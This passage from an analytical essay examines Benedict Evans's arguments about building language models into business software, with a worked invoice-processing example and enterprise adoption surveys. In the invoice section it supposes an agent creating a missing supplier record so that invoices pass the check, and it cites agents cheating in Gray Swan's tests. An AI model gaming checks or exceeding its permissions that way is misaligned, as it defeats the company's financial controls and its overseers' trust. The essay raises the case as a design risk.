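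### Agents that edit documents

His complaint about process has become outdated faster. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (July 2026) introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that creates and edits spreadsheets, slides and documents, and can work on a project for hours. The user can follow its progress, answer its questions and change its direction. This is much closer to Excel than to Battleship, because the work ends up in a file the user can edit.

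*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) cites two other products that move away from chat. Anthropic's Claude Design lets people edit a generated canvas directly, and Google's NotebookLM is organised around sources the user uploads.

This only partly answers Evans's complaint. People who build a spreadsheet themselves know where each number came from. If an agent builds it, they have to trace the formulas afterwards, so they spend some of the time saved on checking. OpenAI advises new users to start with "a task you already know well". That makes mistakes easier to spot, as with Evans's biography, but users still have to think of the task.

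### A different case against chatbots

Ghosh and colleagues also object that a chatbot gives one authoritative answer where a search engine shows several sources. Evans worries that the answer may be wrong, while Ghosh and colleagues worry more about the perspectives it leaves out, even when nothing in it is false. They cite a study in which models from different families, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. By Evans's rule this is an ideal task for an LLM, since a metaphor can't be wrong, but Ghosh and colleagues see it as an example of the harm done by leaving out other perspectives.

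Most of their case is about harms that Evans's product essays don't discuss. They argue that chatbots erode people's skills, displace workers, concentrate economic power and damage the environment. Making chatbots more reliable wouldn't answer these objections and might worsen some of the harms, because people have less reason to practise a skill when the machine is nearly always right. But several of the harms have little to do with chat. A data centre uses electricity whether the request comes from a text box or a button, and they accept that specialised tools built on the same infrastructure would reproduce its harms.

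The remedies Ghosh and colleagues propose overlap with Evans's narrow tools. They exempt specialised assistants from their criticism, and recommend sliders, rule-based editors and structured queries, with natural language as an extra. But they want people to be able to inspect the data behind a recommendation, the alternatives and the uncertainty, while Evans is content for people not to know that a feature uses AI, because most of the last wave of machine learning was built into software that way.

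## What follows for companies that deploy language models?

A company that builds a model into its software has to decide which one controls the other. Evans raised this question in January 2025, in the essay that mentions elevator operators. He wrote that most people starting companies to automate dull back-office work were using the model as an API call, a request one program sends to another. Evans compared this arrangement to putting a horse in harness, because ordinary software controls when the model is called, what input it gets and what happens to its reply.

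The other arrangement puts the model on top. A user asks a question in plain words, and the model decides which queries to run in SAP, where many large companies keep their accounts and orders. Evans saw this as one way to think about agents, which he said might be the next big thing or "might be forgotten in six months". Agents have since become common, but in May 2026 Evans was still asking, on a slide, whether the model goes at the top of the stack or the bottom.

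### Where the errors go

A model inside other software can do only limited damage. If the model extracts an invoice total, for example, the software can reject any output that isn't a number or doesn't fit the other figures. But programmers have to foresee each kind of case.

*Scaffold Wisely* (Sengottuvelu, 2025) starts from that drawback. Sengottuvelu leads applied AI at Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending. He previously built customer-support chatbots on GPT-2 and BERT, early models that reasoned poorly, and had to write code to make the chatbots reliable. He argues that better models make such code disposable. One of his examples is importing a table that could have any layout. Ordinary code can call the model during the import, or the model can control when code runs.

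When the model sits on top of a database, the numbers come straight from the stored records, which would solve half of Evans's census problem. But the model can still choose the wrong query. If a manager asks how much the company spent with a supplier last year, the model might count invoices by payment date when the manager meant order date, or overlook the supplier's second account. SAP would then return an accurate result for the wrong query. Evans suggested that the user might be able to see and validate what the model was doing, but this only helps users who can read a query.

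### An invoice in both designs

This example and its figures are invented, because Evans doesn't work through a case. A company receives 10,000 invoices a month as PDFs. In the first design, a model extracts the supplier, invoice number, individual lines and total from each invoice. It also proposes a cost code, which assigns the bill to a budget. Ordinary software then checks that the lines add up, that the supplier is on the approved list and that the company hasn't already paid an invoice with the same number. Any invoice that fails a check goes to a clerk. The system logs the PDF, the model's output, the result of each check and the name of anyone who made a change.

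Suppose the model misreads a supplier or an amount on 200 invoices and picks the wrong cost code on another 300. The rules catch 190 of the misreadings, such as a line read as 12,000 instead of 1,200, which no longer fits the total. They miss the other 10, perhaps because the model swapped the amounts on two lines, which leaves the total unchanged. They catch none of the wrong cost codes. If the model files a laptop repair under "equipment" instead of "maintenance", the invoice still passes because the code exists, the lines add up and the supplier is real.

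The rules also stop 400 invoices that the model handled correctly, such as those from a new supplier who isn't on the list yet. The clerk therefore sees 590 invoices instead of 10,000, and 310 errors get through.

Better arithmetic checks would remove at most 10 of those. Sending the clerk any invoice with a cost code that is unusual for its supplier would help more. This would catch the laptop repair if the supplier normally does maintenance work, but not if it usually sells laptops. The clerk could also check 300 of the accepted invoices at random, which would turn up about ten errors and give a rough idea of how common they are. If an auditor later finds a repair under the wrong code, the company can use the log to find similar invoices, where the model may well have made the same mistake.

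This trade-off may be reasonable, because the rules catch most of the errors that would send money to the wrong place. A wrong cost code usually just charges the wrong budget, but it can be more serious. If the model records a machine as an ordinary running cost when the company should write it off over ten years, the error changes the reported profit.

In the second design, an agent gets the mailbox, a login to SAP and instructions to process the invoices. It can resolve many of the 400 false alarms itself. If the lines don't add up because the supplier deducted a credit, the agent can find the credit note. It may also choose better cost codes because it can look up the original order. But an agent that finds no record of a supplier could create one, and the invoice would then pass the check whether or not the supplier was real. Some agents cheated often enough in Gray Swan's tests to make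 this a practical concern.

The company can prevent this by not giving the agent permission to add suppliers or release payments. A company can thus combine Evans's two arrangements, with the model choosing the steps within limits that ordinary software sets. Neither arrangement reliably catches a plausible but wrong cost code, because neither has a record of the correct code to compare it with.

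### What companies have done

Evans's May 2026 slides draw on several surveys of how far companies have got with deployment. One of them, the consulting firm Bain's *Executive Survey*, had 197 respondents in the third quarter of 2025. In software development, 40% of pilots had moved into production at scale, compared with 32% in customer service. Evans wrote in September 2026 that roughly half of pilots work, which he considers normal.

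Only 23% of Bain's respondents could tie generative AI to higher revenue or lower costs, but the respondents included companies that had barely started using it. Bain counted 59% as meaningfully adopting the technology, so about 39% of those adopters could point to a financial result. Among respondents whose projects disappointed them, about a third said the technology worked in a pilot but didn't scale.

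Companies that used agents to automate workflows were twice as likely to say AI exceeded their goals as those that used it as an assistant. This might favour letting the model control the workflow, though an automated workflow can also be a fixed sequence of steps with a model inside it, and companies that try agents may already have more experience.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives in late 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. They describe AI adoption as widespread but shallow. The median firm with at least 500 workers expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median smaller firm expected to spend $12,500. Most of the money goes to subscriptions, services and training.

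The executives said AI had raised output per worker in 2025, by an average of 2.1% at large firms and 1.7% at small ones. But their estimates of its effect on revenue and employment imply a gain of only about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up. The executives may also have overestimated the gain, or their staff may have spent the time saved on work that customers don't pay for.

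Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on who is surveyed. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), an earlier summary of the same research, says a majority of firms invested in AI in 2025. A Census Bureau survey with a broader range of respondents put AI use at 18% that December, up from about 9% in early 2024, according to AI News. In the venture capital firm Madrona's survey, *Enterprise AI Report* (2026), 74% of enterprises planned to increase their AI spending over the next year and 1% planned to cut it.

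Evans takes his figures on spending by type of work from his former employer, Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Coding leads by nearly a factor of ten, and customer support and search are the next largest general uses. Tan (2026), in *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI*, explains that the figures come mainly from the revenue of independent start-ups and leave out products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

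Evans's rule predicts coding's lead, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Tan agrees that this is crucial but lists other causes. Models have a huge amount of public code to learn from, and engineers are expensive, like new tools, and can adopt them without coordinating with many colleagues. Evans similarly told Stratechery in February 2026 that software developers are generally free to decide how they do their job. All these explanations predict that coding comes first, so its lead is weak evidence for any one of them.

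Marketing is a better test of Evans's rule. The rule groups it with coding, but marketing isn't among Tan's leading categories. Baslandze and colleagues, however, find marketing and product development among the most common uses. Perhaps marketers do this work in a general chatbot on a cheap subscription, which would add little to a start-up's revenue.

Evans's rule about checking fits customer support less well, because a customer who asks about a refund often can't tell whether the answer is wrong. Tan attributes success in customer support to narrow requests, written procedures and the ease of handing a difficult case to a person. These are ways to design a product around a model that makes mistakes, so they support Evans's view that errors are a product problem more than they support his rule.

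Baslandze and colleagues found that productivity gains were most consistently associated with investing to develop products and reach customers, and had no robust link to investing to cut labour costs. This fits badly with Evans's caption to a chart from the finance survey, which says that companies automate the obvious uses first and that innovation takes longer. The finding is only a correlation, based on executives' stated reasons for investing, but it suggests that some of the newer uses are already raising productivity.

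### Work that nobody thinks to automate

Evans's September 2026 essay, *AI, tools and transformation*, describes an obstacle that has little to do with errors. Big companies gave everyone Microsoft's Copilot, or perhaps ChatGPT or Claude. A few people use it a lot, more use it a couple of times a week, and many hardly use it at all. Evans thinks this is partly a training problem, but mostly the problem a company would have had in 1983 if it had given everyone a PC and the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3. The spreadsheet would have been useful, but the company would have needed something else to make its invoice processing efficient.

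Somebody first has to notice the tasks that AI could do. Evans's earlier point that most people are not tool builders explains the demand for "forward-deployed engineers", who go into a business such as a law firm and look for these tasks. Even tool builders often miss them. Evans writes that many successful software companies came after half a dozen failed attempts that hadn't found quite the right problem or approach.

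Companies that deploy language models also have to get everyone to change how they work. An employee with a great idea for accounts payable can't impose it on 500 people in five departments with different systems and regulators. Rolling it out that widely takes a purchase, a decision and "an 18-month sales process".

Evans distinguishes improvised work from institutionalised work. A firm that hires five or ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, while the accounting firm PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, uses dedicated software. Once many people do a task often and in the same way, with revenue and risk attached, the company needs audit, security, maintenance and accountability. Evans expects the small firm to reach that point eventually if it keeps growing, though AI might let it keep its spreadsheet for longer.

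Nearly all of this would remain if models stopped making mistakes. A company with a perfect invoice reader would still have to notice that its clerks were wasting time, decide who may approve what and persuade its departments to change. If two departments disagree about which of them pays for laptop repairs, no cost code is right until someone settles the argument. Clerks could stop looking for misread totals, but the company would still need controls against fraud, since a model can read an invoice perfectly even if the invoice is fraudulent.

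Evans argues mostly from the history of earlier technologies and offers little data. The finance survey partly supports his argument. Firms that had not invested in AI said their main reasons included an untrained workforce, but also immature technology and uncertainty about what it can do. The workforce and technology obstacles both seem to matter, and better models would help only with the technology obstacles.

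### Could general agents replace specialised software?

Evans conceded in January 2025 that the companies building AI products were making "a bet that the generative AI won't generalise entirely". If one model could do everything, nobody would need the separate products. Some people expect roughly that outcome, and Utopai's *Software Will Stop Being a Thing* (2026) questions whether people will keep developing software products at all. In July 2026, OpenAI turned its coding agent Codex into the new ChatGPT, and Stratechery asked whether the company was abandoning chat, the category it had pioneered.

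In the February 2026 interview, Evans accepted part of this view. He said that software had become ten or perhaps a hundred times quicker and cheaper to make, and that ChatGPT might one day do what a start-up's product does. But he called it "delusional" to think that middle managers in accounts payable would build their own tools instead of buying them.

Evans said that a typical big American company has 350 to 450 subscription apps, and called each one a "thin SQL wrapper", meaning a database with some screens on top. Customers pay for the knowledge of which five buttons belong on the screen, and for a supplier they can hold responsible when something goes wrong.

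In his May slides, Evans developed this into a thesis that AI labs can't build or generate all the apps, so models will become infrastructure and innovation will happen in the software above them. He called the thesis provisional and warned that the answers might be wrong. Evans gave four presentations called *AI eats the world*. *Presentations* lists his newest as *AI Questions*, which he gave at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026.

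The thesis is weakest in assuming that a person has to notice the task. In the same interview, Evans wondered what would happen if a company analysed all its email, calendars and meeting notes and "actually knew everything that was happening". An agent with that access could discover that 200 people spend an hour a day retyping invoices, without an entrepreneur or visiting engineer. It still couldn't order five departments to change, but managers might agree sooner if it could show them a working replacement the same afternoon.

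Companies are still buying software. Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian (2026), in *Why AI Isn’t Killing SaaS Yet*, discuss business spending data from Ramp, where Kharazian is lead economist. They consider predictions of a "SaaSpocalypse", or collapse of subscription software, overblown. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, reports that more than half of companies' AI spending in 2025 went to applications, and that companies preferred buying to building. But software contracts often last a year or more, so spending would be slow to reflect any switch to the agents of 2026.

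Agents might also replace some kinds of software and leave others in place. In the invoice example, a good general agent would make a specialised invoice-processing product unnecessary. The agent would still need SAP's list of approved suppliers, payment records and limits on who can release money, so it would hurt SAP much less than the start-up selling the invoice product.
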